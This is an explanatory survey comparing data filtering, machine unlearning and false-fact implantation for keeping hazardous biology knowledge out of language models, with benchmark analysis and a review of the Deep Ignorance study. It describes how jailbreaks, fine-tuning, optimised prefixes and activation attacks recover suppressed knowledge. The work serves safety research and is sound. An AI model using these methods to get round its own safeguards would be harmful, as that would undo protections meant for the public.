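# Filtering, unlearning or false facts: which best keeps hazardous knowledge out of a language model

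## Three ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of a language model

A large language model learns facts and methods from the text its developer trains it on. Those that could help a person cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon, are usually called hazardous knowledge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use such weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites that statement alongside similar ones from Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

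A developer can respond by changing the model's knowledge in three main ways. Pretraining data filtering removes text on the dangerous subject before the first training run. Machine unlearning changes an already trained model so that it no longer shows the knowledge. False-fact implantation trains the model to treat plausible false versions of the facts as true.

Refusal training, the most common safeguard, teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the hazardous knowledge in place, so a user who finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusal) can still get that knowledge. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argues that once an attack bypasses the refusal, the model can still reach the internal states that produce harmful output.

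### Where in training each method acts

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. The training procedure adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, so that the token that actually comes next becomes more likely. Most of a model's factual knowledge enters at this stage. A shorter stage called annealing, or midtraining, often follows, in which the developer resets the learning rate and gives high-quality and specialised text a larger share of the data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and another 50 billion in annealing. Annealing matters more for filtering than its length suggests, because specialised scientific text makes up more of it.

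Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and refusal training is part of this stage. Customers use it to fit a model to their own work. The prompt comes last, and is the text that a user or a search tool gives the model. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model can use the facts in it only while they remain in its context.

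Developers filter the pretraining and annealing data, so they cannot add filtering to a finished model without training again. Unlearning comes after pretraining, normally as a special kind of fine-tuning. Implantation usually comes after pretraining too, though O'Brien and colleagues mixed their false documents into the annealing stage.

### What each method leaves in the weights

Suppose the fact to keep out of a model is that Pellock blue, an invented pottery glaze, turns blue only if the kiln reaches 1,140 °C. The temperature appears on a few hundred web pages and in some ceramics papers. A model trained to refuse has learned the temperature but declines to state it.

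With filtering, the developer searches the training text for terms associated with the glaze and removes the documents that contain them, so that the model is never trained on the figure. The model may still estimate the figure fairly well, because its training text covers hundreds of other glazes. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) raise this problem for unlearning in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, where they note that a model may rebuild removed knowledge by recombining the harmless knowledge that remains. The same reasoning applies to a filtered model. A filter can also miss a page that describes the glaze without naming it.

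An unlearned model did learn the figure, but further training has since suppressed it. Asked about Pellock blue, it may produce gibberish or pick a temperature at random. Under Barez and colleagues' strict definition of the goal, the system should neither exhibit nor retain the target knowledge, while everything unrelated stays intact. A method can stop a model from exhibiting knowledge that it still retains, and its outputs then look like those of a model that has lost the knowledge.

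Implantation fills the gap with a false fact. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), the developer trains the model on many machine-written workshop notes, supplier pages and exam answers that all give the false figure of 980 °C, and the model then answers "980 °C" in fluent prose. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used SDF to implant, among other claims, that cakes bake at 450 °F (the usual figure is 350 °F). If the model learned the true temperature in pretraining, its weights may now hold both versions, which compete. If the developer filtered out the true temperature before implanting the false one, the weights should hold only the false one.

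Researchers use these terms more loosely than they are defined here. Barez and colleagues count fine-tuning on curated data as a form of unlearning, whether the data consists of stock refusals or altered text, such as a version of the Harry Potter books with every name replaced. A claim that a model has "unlearned" something can therefore describe quite different states of the weights.

### How the main unlearning methods work

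Nearly every unlearning method needs two bodies of text. The forget set contains the knowledge to remove, and the retain set represents the knowledge to keep.

Gradient ascent is the simplest approach. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model gives little probability to the true continuation. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set instead. Barez and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

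$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\,\log M(y \mid x)$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set and $M(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the continuation $y$ after the text $x$. Each step makes "1,140 °C" a less likely ending to a sentence about Pellock blue. But the weights that carry this fact also carry grammar and the firing temperatures of other glazes, and the reversed updates disrupt those as well, sometimes to the point of collapse. The common remedy adds a term that holds the model to its former behaviour on other text, or restricts the updates to the weights most closely tied to the target.

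Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it. They keep a frozen copy of the original model, choose one layer, and draw a random direction $u$ that stays the same throughout. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(t) - h_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2$$

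Here $h_{\text{new}}(t)$ and $h_{\text{old}}(t)$ are the activations of the changed and the frozen model at token $t$, $c$ sets the target size of the misdirected activations, and $\alpha$ weights the retain term. On forget-set text, the first term drives the activations towards a large, meaningless vector that later layers have trouble processing. The second term keeps activations on retain-set text where they were. To save memory, Li and colleagues update only the chosen layer and the two before it. They concede that changing three layers may obscure the knowledge more than remove it.

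Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers to use as the retain set, but RMU worked better with Wikitext, a collection of general Wikipedia articles, because a retain set too similar to the forget set tended to teach the removed material back to the model. The drawback of using Wikitext is that nothing in the training shows the model how hazardous biology differs from closely related harmless biology.

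Circuit breaking grew out of RMU. Zou and colleagues drop the random target and ask only that the new activations on harmful text be unlike the old ones. Their rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two activation vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The ReLU function turns negative values into zero, so training stops pushing the vectors apart once they are at right angles. A retain term like RMU's protects the model's behavior on ordinary text. Zou and colleagues' schedule starts with almost all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weight on both terms. Training adjusts small add-on matrices called LoRA adapters. O'Brien and colleagues, who compare circuit breaking with filtering, train these adapters at six layers spread through the network.

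Circuit breaking began as a safeguard against harmful output, though researchers often group it with unlearning. Zou and colleagues proposed it as an alternative to refusal training. They trained it on examples of harmful replies so that it would interrupt the model partway into such a reply, whatever the subject. Researchers later used it to erase a body of facts. For Pellock blue, the difference is that a circuit breaker reacts to the model's processing of the topic, so it could in principle trip even when the prompt contains the temperature.

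### Four kinds of adversary

How hard the knowledge is to recover depends on what the person trying to recover it can touch.

| Adversary's access | What the adversary can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Rephrase a question, add worked examples, try jailbreaks | The weights, the monitoring, and filters on input and output |
| Prompts plus search or documents | Also place a text that contains the answer in the prompt | The same, and the search tool if the developer supplies it |
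| A fine-tuning service | Train the model on chosen examples without seeing the weights | Which examples to accept, and any treatment of the model before it goes into service |
| The full weights | Retrain the model, inspect or alter its activations, strip out filters, combine attacks | Nothing, once copies are in circulation |

Anyone can download and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, and the last row applies to it from the day of release. Li and colleagues point out that the provider of a fine-tuning service can apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and just before deploying the model, which would remove hazardous knowledge the customer had added. They therefore leave fine-tuning after unlearning out of their threat model.

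An adversary who can find the right paper to give the model can also read it, and O'Brien and colleagues note that the model may then add little. How much it adds depends on whether the hard part is finding the facts or understanding them.

### What the advocates of each method predict

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that attackers will find it much harder to elicit harmful behaviour from a model that could not learn unsafe knowledge in pretraining. Their paper opens with a passage by Jain and colleagues (2023), who argue that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that the model keeps. On that view, a little more fine-tuning should remove a safeguard that was added by fine-tuning, whereas a filtered model has no hidden knowledge to recover. *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by EleutherAI, which led the work, applies the idea to jailbreaks, arguing that a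 model that does not know how to make a bomb is of little use to a bomb-maker even if it never refuses. The group does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, but hopes it will be resistant enough to stop people who have little data. Li and colleagues had already identified fine-tuning as filtering's weak point, since users may use it to put the knowledge back.

Li and colleagues predict that after unlearning, a model behind an interface will lack the knowledge a malicious user needs even if it is jailbroken. For open-weight models, they expect unlearning to hinder misuse of the model as released, but they state that it does not address relearning. Zou and colleagues claim that circuit breaking should hold even against attacks that nobody has yet devised, because it targets the internal representation behind a harmful reply, which should be the same whichever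 attack triggers it. They consider attacks that use prompts, images or direct interference with activations and leave the weights unchanged.

Advocates of implantation hope the false version will replace the true one. Slocum and colleagues test how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They check whether the model uses the claim in reasoning about related matters, holds to it under argument and long reflection, and represents it internally as it represents true statements. A model that met all three criteria would plan a whole pottery workshop around an implanted firing temperature of 980 °C. None of the criteria tests whether fine-tuning can recover the true version. O'Brien and colleagues make the clearest prediction about that. They expected that if filtering makes a model harder to tamper with, also teaching it wrong information would make it harder still.

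### WMDP-Bio and the use of proxies

Researchers can't openly test these predictions on real weapons knowledge, because publishing the most dangerous questions and answers would itself be hazardous. Instead, they test proxy knowledge, which is harmless but closely related to the hazardous kind. In the glaze example, a tester would ask about the ingredients of Pellock blue and the firing of similar glazes, and infer from the answers whether the critical temperature is likely to be in the model too.

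The standard test of hazardous biology knowledge is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the whole benchmark, which at first had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The later conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) counts 1,273 of these in WMDP-Bio. Specialists wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The team withheld 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to publish and used them to check whether the public questions were a good proxy for hazardous knowledge. The one model they tested scored similarly on both sets.

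Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%, although some answers can be guessed from the form of the question. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine that knowledge into a working plan.

*The WMDP Benchmark* provides a forget set along with its questions, made up of the biology papers from which the team drew them. Much later work has followed its approach. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, still uses its forget sets, Wikitext as the retain set, and RMU as a baseline. O'Brien and colleagues count 24,453 documents in the biology forget set, which its owners share with registered users. They drew on this set for their filter's list of terms and also used it as the text on which an attacker fine-tunes the model.

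## How to measure whether knowledge is gone or only hidden

A low score on WMDP-Bio does not show whether a model lacks the biology, hides it or holds false versions of it. To find out, a tester needs to define "gone" and then use an attack that should fail if the knowledge is gone.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, call unlearning exact if the resulting model's outputs are statistically indistinguishable from those of a model trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Retraining a large model just to check a safeguard is usually too expensive. A filtered model is roughly the same as the retrained one if the filter caught the relevant text, so developers can use it for the comparison instead.

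Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a condition on the weights instead. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, which was 1948 but which nobody could tell from 1949 by guesswork. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. With $\theta$ for the original weights, $U$ for the unlearning procedure and $Y$ for the true answer, the condition is

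$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real model. Researchers estimate it by attacking the model and seeing what comes back.

### Setting up a fair comparison

A comparison between safeguards needs four steps.

1. Train an unprotected reference model on the full data, and train the protected models with the same architecture, optimiser and number of tokens. Filtering shrinks the training set, so O'Brien and colleagues ran through their filtered data slightly more than once to make up the difference.
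2. Adjust the strength of each safeguard until all the protected models have lost about the same amount of general ability.
3. Attack every model with the same data, but search for the best attack settings separately for each one.
4. Test on material that the attack did not use, and repeat the attack with several random seeds.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) follows this procedure closely. It proposes a safeguard that adds regular gradient-ascent steps on medical text during a filtered model's pretraining, with medicine standing in for hazardous knowledge. It compares this safeguard with filtering alone and with RMU applied to a filtered model, at four model sizes from 113 million to about 1 billion weights.

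Models being compared should have similar general ability, because a badly damaged model also fails questions about weapons. Glarou and Jaggi gave RMU as much medical text as their own method used. They then kept the RMU setting that resisted fine-tuning longest among those with broadly comparable general performance. Deeb and Roger accepted any setting in which the model lost at most 5% of its original accuracy on the retain questions.

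Average loss on general text can hide damage to subjects close to the target. Glarou and Jaggi trained two versions of their safeguard that differed only in how the optimiser stored its records, and the two had almost the same loss on general text. On biology abstracts, however, one version's loss exceeded the reference model's by 0.57 and the other's by 25.6. A tester should therefore measure loss on the nearest harmless subject separately.

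A poorly tuned attack can cause the opposite error, making a weak defence look strong. To guard against this, Glarou and Jaggi searched over learning rates for each model and checked that the next rate down and the next rate up were both slower or failed. They also found that attacks progressed more slowly when they used a different optimiser from the one used in pretraining. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to resist harmful fine-tuning by adding noise to the model's representations of harmful text. After a long search over learning rates and training lengths, they found that fine-tuning the RepNoise model produced accuracy as high as fine-tuning the original model.

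### Relearning cost

Relearning cost is the smallest number of fine-tuning tokens at which the protected model predicts target text as well as the reference model does. If $M_{a,n}$ is the protected model $M$ after an attack with settings $a$ has trained it on $n$ tokens, then

$$C(M) = \min_{a}\; \min\{\, n : L_{\text{target}}(M_{a,n}) \le L_{\text{target}}(M_{\text{ref}}) \,\}$$

where $L_{\text{target}}$ is the loss on held-out target text and $M_{\text{ref}}$ is the unprotected reference model. Glarou and Jaggi use articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, for both the attack and the test, and keep the two sets of articles apart.

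The raw count is hard to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies of fine-tuning attacks, whose longest runs ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps with batches of 1 to 128 examples. Deeb and Roger object that the number of steps has no reliable baseline, so nobody can tell whether 500 steps means that the knowledge was hidden or that the model learned it afresh. Dividing by the cost of a filtered model supplies the baseline:

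$$R(M) = \frac{C(M)}{C(M_{\text{filtered}})}$$

A ratio well below 1 suggests that the protected model kept some of the knowledge, because it learned the material faster than a model that had seen little of it. A ratio near 1 means that the safeguard works about as well as not teaching the material. A ratio above 1 means that the protected model learned more slowly than that other model, but this doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a safeguard can also slow learning by obstructing fine-tuning.

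The ratio also cancels some effects of the experimental set-up. In Glarou and Jaggi's smallest models, relearning after filtering alone took 0.13 million tokens with one optimiser and 0.27 million with another. When RMU was added to filtering, it took 0.17 and 0.32 million. Changing the optimiser roughly doubled both counts, but the ratio moved only from about 1.3 to 1.2.

The ratio also has weaknesses. Each step of the attack used 40,960 tokens, so the denominator of 0.13 million tokens is about three steps, and one step more or less would change the ratio a good deal. A high multiple of a very small number of tokens may also still be a small number. Anyone judging a claim of resistance needs the ratio to compare methods and the raw token count to judge how much work an attack would take.

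Loss on target text is also only one way to judge when an attack has recovered the knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi separately measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answers to medical exam questions. Before the attack, the loss of their filtered model with 521 million weights on these answers was 1.37 above the reference model's. When the attack had brought its loss on PubMed articles down to the reference level, its loss on the answers was 1.54 above. The attack had closed the gap on the articles without narrowing the gap on the exam answers.

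The likely reason is that the loss on an article averages over every word. Much medical prose is predictable once a model has learned the style and common vocabulary, and few of the words state facts that an examiner would ask about. Fine-tuning on articles may also have made the model slightly worse at answering questions of any kind, since its loss on non-medical questions rose by 0.09.

Conversely, an attacker who trains on exam questions may pass an accuracy threshold while the model's loss on research papers stays high. Accuracy is more relevant to misuse, but in small models it often stays near chance, and loss shows changes that accuracy misses. Anyone reporting how much training it takes to relearn the knowledge should state which threshold they used, and preferably give results for both.

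### Telling recovery from re-teaching

If an attacker fine-tunes a model on a page that gives the firing temperature of Pellock blue, and the model then states the temperature, it may have kept the fact all along or just learned it from the page. Measuring how much fine-tuning on the forget set it takes to bring the answers back doesn't distinguish between these cases. That is acceptable for estimating how much effort an attack takes, since a real attacker doesn't care where the answer came from, but it can't show what was in the weights before the attack.

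Deeb and Roger distinguish removed knowledge from hidden knowledge by splitting the forget set. The developer first applies unlearning to all the facts. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on one part, the attack facts (their $T$), and the tester asks only about the rest, the test facts (their $V$). The facts must be independent, so that knowing all the others doesn't help anyone guess a given fact. If training on the firing temperatures of forty glazes brings back the temperature of a forty-first, the model must have kept it, because the attack never supplied it. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) also requires that the relearning text give no direct information about the test queries.

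The attack can work because unlearning suppresses all the facts together. Training the model to state some of them again may undo the suppression of the rest too.

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, using historical dates, general exam questions and a thinned version of WMDP. The thinning was severe. To get facts independent enough, they cut 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785. Each trial used 628 questions for the attack and 157 for the test. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but attacked and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that a safeguard tied to one format would not pass. The three main methods were gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on the wrong answers to each question. They scored each one by its recovery rate:

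$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after the attack}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after the same attack}}$$

The attack is also run on the original model, because fine-tuning on questions also teaches the question format, and any score gain from learning the format should not count as recovered knowledge.

For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain questions to 25%, the attack recovered most of the forgotten dates. The recovery rate somewhat overstates the attack's success because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would score about 25% and so have a recovery rate of 36%. At a recovery rate of 88%, the attack would still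 have restored about 81% of the original model's score above chance.

Deeb and Roger got a different result on one data set, for which they invented people with random birth years, taught these to the model by fine-tuning, and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient ascent and wrong-answer training, though still high for RMU. They suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is shallow and therefore easier to remove. If so, benchmarks that test unlearning on invented facts taught by fine-tuning overstate how thoroughly it removes the knowledge developers care about.

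In an earlier version of the experiment, the attack did recover the birthdays. But the list contained a few duplicate names with different birthdays, and the result reversed once Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates.

This early work covers methods published by 2024 and has no filtered model for comparison. Recovery of the independent facts is strong evidence that the model had kept them, but failure to recover them is weak evidence that it had not, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, where training on the others would not reach it. The split also works only for separate facts, not for skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent pieces.

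Researchers also need to check independence by running the same attack on a model that never knew the facts. Deeb and Roger did this for the birthdays and got at most 31.2% accuracy, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. TOFU, a popular benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, fails this check. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model that predates TOFU on 100 to 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, although it had no knowledge of these authors to recover. For biology, a filtered model can serve as the control.

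Prompts can also re-teach a model. Some attacks use a computer search to find a string of tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues calculate that a string of 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits of information, while the answers to 55% of the WMDP-Bio questions amount to about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain those answers. To test this, they trained a small model on the WMDP-Bio answers, found a string that worked on it, and placed the string before the same questions to the untrained version. The untrained version's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. This suggests that the string supplied answers but doesn't prove it, because the untrained version already had some knowledge of biology, which the string may have helped it use.

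They recommend that a test give the model as little information as possible. One measure that does this is the adversarial compression ratio, which is the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly. If a five-token prompt makes the model produce a fifty-token passage, most of the passage must have come from the model.

### Shortcuts in multiple-choice questions

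O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. When they showed three large language models the four options without the question, the models scored between 50% and 55%. At least one of these models was trained on data collected before the benchmark came out, so it could not have memorised the answers.

They removed the 405 of the 1,273 questions that all three models guessed correctly from the options alone, which left a robust subset of 868. The table gives the scores of their unfiltered model and of the model with their stronger filter, which discards every document containing two or more terms from a list. The last column is the fall in score divided by the unfiltered model's margin above the 25% expected by chance. For the full set this is (52.79 − 39.91) / (52.79 − 25), or 46%.

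| Questions | Number | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Share of above-chance score removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,273 | 52.79% | 39.91% | 46% |
| Guessable from the options | 405 | 73.33% | 49.14% | 50% |
| Robust subset | 868 | 43.20% | 34.68% | 47% |
| Cloze subset | 1,076 | 36.34% | 24.44% | All of it |

Removing the shortcut questions lowers both models' scores but hardly changes the share that filtering removes. In another set of results in the same paper, the two models score 42.97% and 35.37% on the robust subset, which would make the share 42%, so differences of a few points mean little.

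Because of these shortcuts, the filtered model's 39.91% on the full set may not reflect much leftover knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores higher. The 405 guessable questions still test some biology, since filtering halved the model's margin on them. A model that knows some biology can probably reject options that are false whatever the question was. The robust subset may also contain some shortcuts, because a question stayed in if at least one of the three models guessed it wrong.

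A filtered model might also score low because the filter removed so many exam-style documents that the model never learned to handle the format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning both an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that matched their list of terms. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust subset and the gap between them stayed the same, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered model's low score.

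The cloze test removes the list of options, so the model can't compare them or look for the odd one out. The tester gives it only the question, calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, corrects for answer length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues had to drop 197 questions that make no sense without a list, such as those with "both A and C" among the answers.

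On the cloze test, the filtered model scored 24.44%, which is chance, so filtering appears to have removed all of the knowledge, whereas the multiple-choice test suggested it removed about half. Part of the difference may be real. Recognising a correct answer in a list takes less knowledge than connecting it to a question unaided, and a filtered model could have enough for only the easier task. But the cloze test is also less sensitive. The unfiltered model scored only 36.34%, about 11 points above chance, and with 1,076 questions the sampling error is about 2.6 points either way. A filtered model that kept nearly a fifth of that 11-point margin could still get this result.

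The format of the test also affects how well attacks appear to work. Feng and colleagues found that an optimised prompt brought an unlearned model almost back to its original accuracy when they scored the probability of the answer letters, but helped little when the model had to write the answer out. Claims that a safeguard has failed therefore need the same check on format as claims that it has worked.

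### Scoring a model that holds false facts

Accuracy counts answers only as right or wrong, but if a model was trained on false facts, the tester also needs to record whether each wrong answer is the implanted one. Suppose two models each give the correct temperature for 5 glazes out of 100. The first gives the implanted temperature for 90 of the others, while the second gives it for 10 and produces nonsense for the other 85. Their accuracy is the same, but only the first has learned most of the false facts. Neither accuracy nor the number of implanted answers shows whether the true temperatures are still in the weights.

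Chen and colleagues test a method of this kind, which trains a model to prefer invented answers over true ones, but they score it only by the share of the true answer's words that appear, in order, in the model's reply. An invented birthplace and a refusal to answer can get the same score. A long false sentence may even score high, because it differs from the true one by only a word or two.

The three-way score is most useful before and after an attack that trains on other facts from the forget set.

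| Usual answer before the attack | Usual answer after it | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted | True | The model had kept the truth under the falsehood |
| Implanted | Implanted | The falsehood held, and the truth may or may not remain |
| Implanted | Neither | The falsehood gave way, with no sign of the truth |
| Neither | True | The model had kept the truth without taking up the falsehood |

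Deeb and Roger's wrong-answer training, which trained the model on every wrong option for each question, is a crude version of implantation. It lowered accuracy less than the other methods, and the attack still recovered the true answers for facts from pretraining. Low accuracy before the attack would therefore not have been evidence that the model had lost those facts.

A tester can use a cloze test to look for traces of the truth without fine-tuning the model. The test compares the probabilities the model gives to a glaze's true temperature of 1,140 °C, the implanted 980 °C, and a control. The control is an equally plausible temperature, such as 1,060 °C, that appears in none of the training documents. If the model gives the true temperature a higher probability than the control across many glazes, it has probably kept some knowledge of the truth, even if it ranks the implanted temperature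 above both. The tester should also run the test on a model that never saw the true temperatures, in case they are simply easier to guess.

All of this requires the developer to record one implanted answer for each test question. O'Brien and colleagues had language models rewrite whole biology papers with false content, so the WMDP-Bio questions had no matching false answers to look for. Training on these papers often raised the scores of filtered models, and the researchers suspected that the biological vocabulary had made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions. Scoring answers only as right or wrong could not show whether the models had also come to treat any of the false content as true.

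## The experiment that put filtering, unlearning and false documents to the same tests

Researchers usually test a safeguard on whichever model they have, using their own attacks, so results from different papers are hard to compare. *Deep Ignorance* comes closest to a common test of all three methods. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released it in August 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They trained models that differ only in their data and safeguards, then ran the same attacks on them.

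The comparison is uneven because the study is mainly about filtering. The team tested only one unlearning method, circuit breaking, and tried false biology documents only in models already trained on filtered data.

Every model has 6.9 billion weights and trained on only 550 billion tokens, so all of them are weak for their size. The team stopped training the unfiltered model once it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio and spent the rest of the computing budget on filtered versions. The unfiltered model scored 52.79%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model only slightly larger, scored 72.43%. The experiment's models are also base models, which predict text and have had no separate training as assistants. A larger or longer-trained model may learn more from the few relevant pages that a filter misses and infer more from the harmless biology that remains, so filtering could work less well at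 that scale.

### Building the filter

The filter has two stages. For the first, O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, to extract key terms from the papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set and build a blocklist of about 6,000 terms that rarely occur in other writing. A program then searched every training document for these terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two. About 92% of pretraining documents and 91% of annealing documents passed this stage, which took very little computation because looking up words needs no neural network.

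Documents with two or more blocked terms go to a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large that estimates how likely a document is to contain proxy knowledge. The team trained it on 198,184 documents, including the forget-set papers, general biology papers and ordinary web text. The classifier removes any document with an estimated probability above 0.0105, so a document is kept only if its estimated chance of being harmless is at least about 99%.

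The strong filter doesn't use the classifier. It removes every document with two or more blocked terms, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96% of documents. The filters are more alike than their names imply, since they treat 500 billion of the 550 billion tokens identically.

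Both filters remove a lot of harmless text. On a labelled test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the proxy documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were proxy documents. The team looked at samples of the removed text and found news articles about the economic effects of COVID-19. Most of the removed pages from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, also looked harmless.

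Filtering took little compute compared with training. The version that took the most, which used the classifier in both stages of training, required 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² used to train one model. About half of the filtering operations came from a large model writing extra examples to train the classifier. A developer training a bigger model would not need more of these examples, so filtering's share of compute should fall as models grow.

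The team trained models with four combinations of two filters, the blocklist alone and the blocklist plus classifier. The table gives the models' scores on two versions of WMDP-Bio (the robust subset of multiple-choice questions and the cloze test). It also gives their scores on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, and their average on four general tests including MMLU.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Robust subset | Cloze | MMLU | General average |
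|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist (strong filter) | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist (weak filter) | Blocklist and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

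The four filtered models are hard to tell apart on biology. The robust subset has 868 questions, so the sampling error is about 3 points either way, as large as the gap between the best and worst of the four. Removing nearly twice as many annealing documents therefore added little or no protection.

General ability barely changed. The weak filter seems to have raised the average score by almost 2 points, but nearly all of that comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47.08% to 54.05%. The unfiltered model scores 51.87% on the same test elsewhere in the paper, so most of the gain is probably noise. O'Brien and colleagues claim no net loss only for subjects other than biology.

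The filter's blocklist and much of its classifier's training data came from the same collection of papers as the WMDP-Bio questions. A developer trying to filter out real weapons knowledge might not have a collection that covers the dangerous material so closely, and the filter might then miss more.

### The choice of circuit breaking as the rival

O'Brien and colleagues chose circuit breaking because Che and colleagues (2025) had compared a range of safeguards and found it the most resistant to tampering. They applied it to the unfiltered model both alone and with latent adversarial training (LAT). In LAT, a second process repeatedly alters the model's activations to draw out the unwanted behaviour, while training teaches the model to suppress it anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) had found that LAT made such safeguards somewhat harder to remove.

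They left out TAR, a method designed to survive fine-tuning, because it was expensive and delicate to run. Earlier tests had also found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. They did not test RMU or gradient ascent either. In their shorter account of the work, O'Brien and colleagues say they did not focus on unlearning and suggest comparing filtering with unlearning algorithms in future work. Anyone who cites *Deep Ignorance* as proof that filtering beats unlearning is relying on a comparison with one family of unlearning methods.

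### Attacks that leave the weights unchanged

| Test or attack | What the attacker adds | Which safeguard held up better |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | Nothing | Circuit breaking on multiple choice, filtering on cloze, both by a little |
| Few-shot prompt | 16 solved questions | Circuit breaking |
| Optimised prefix | A string found by computer search | Filtering, on average |
| Latent-space attack | Changes to the model's activations | Circuit breaking with LAT on multiple choice, filtering on cloze |
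| Benign fine-tuning | General Wikipedia text | Filtering |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | The forget-set papers | Filtering, by a wide margin |

On plain questions, which safeguard looks better depends on whether the test is multiple-choice or cloze. A likely reason is that a filtered model still processes biology normally, so it can use general knowledge of the subject to reject some of the multiple-choice options, whereas circuit breaking disrupts that processing and the model has trouble comparing the options at all. The cloze test has no options for a filtered model to reject.

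The few-shot attack begins the prompt with 16 questions and their correct answers, none of them from the test. These examples show the model the format and the kind of subject. Filtered models resisted this attack better than the unfiltered model but less well than circuit-broken ones.

O'Brien and colleagues made the optimised prefix by using a computer search to find one string of tokens that made correct answers more likely on 32 held-out questions. They then put the string in front of every test question. Feng and colleagues object that an optimised prompt may simply contain the answers, but this objection is much weaker here because the search never used the test questions. The search ran for only 20 steps, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who search for longer.

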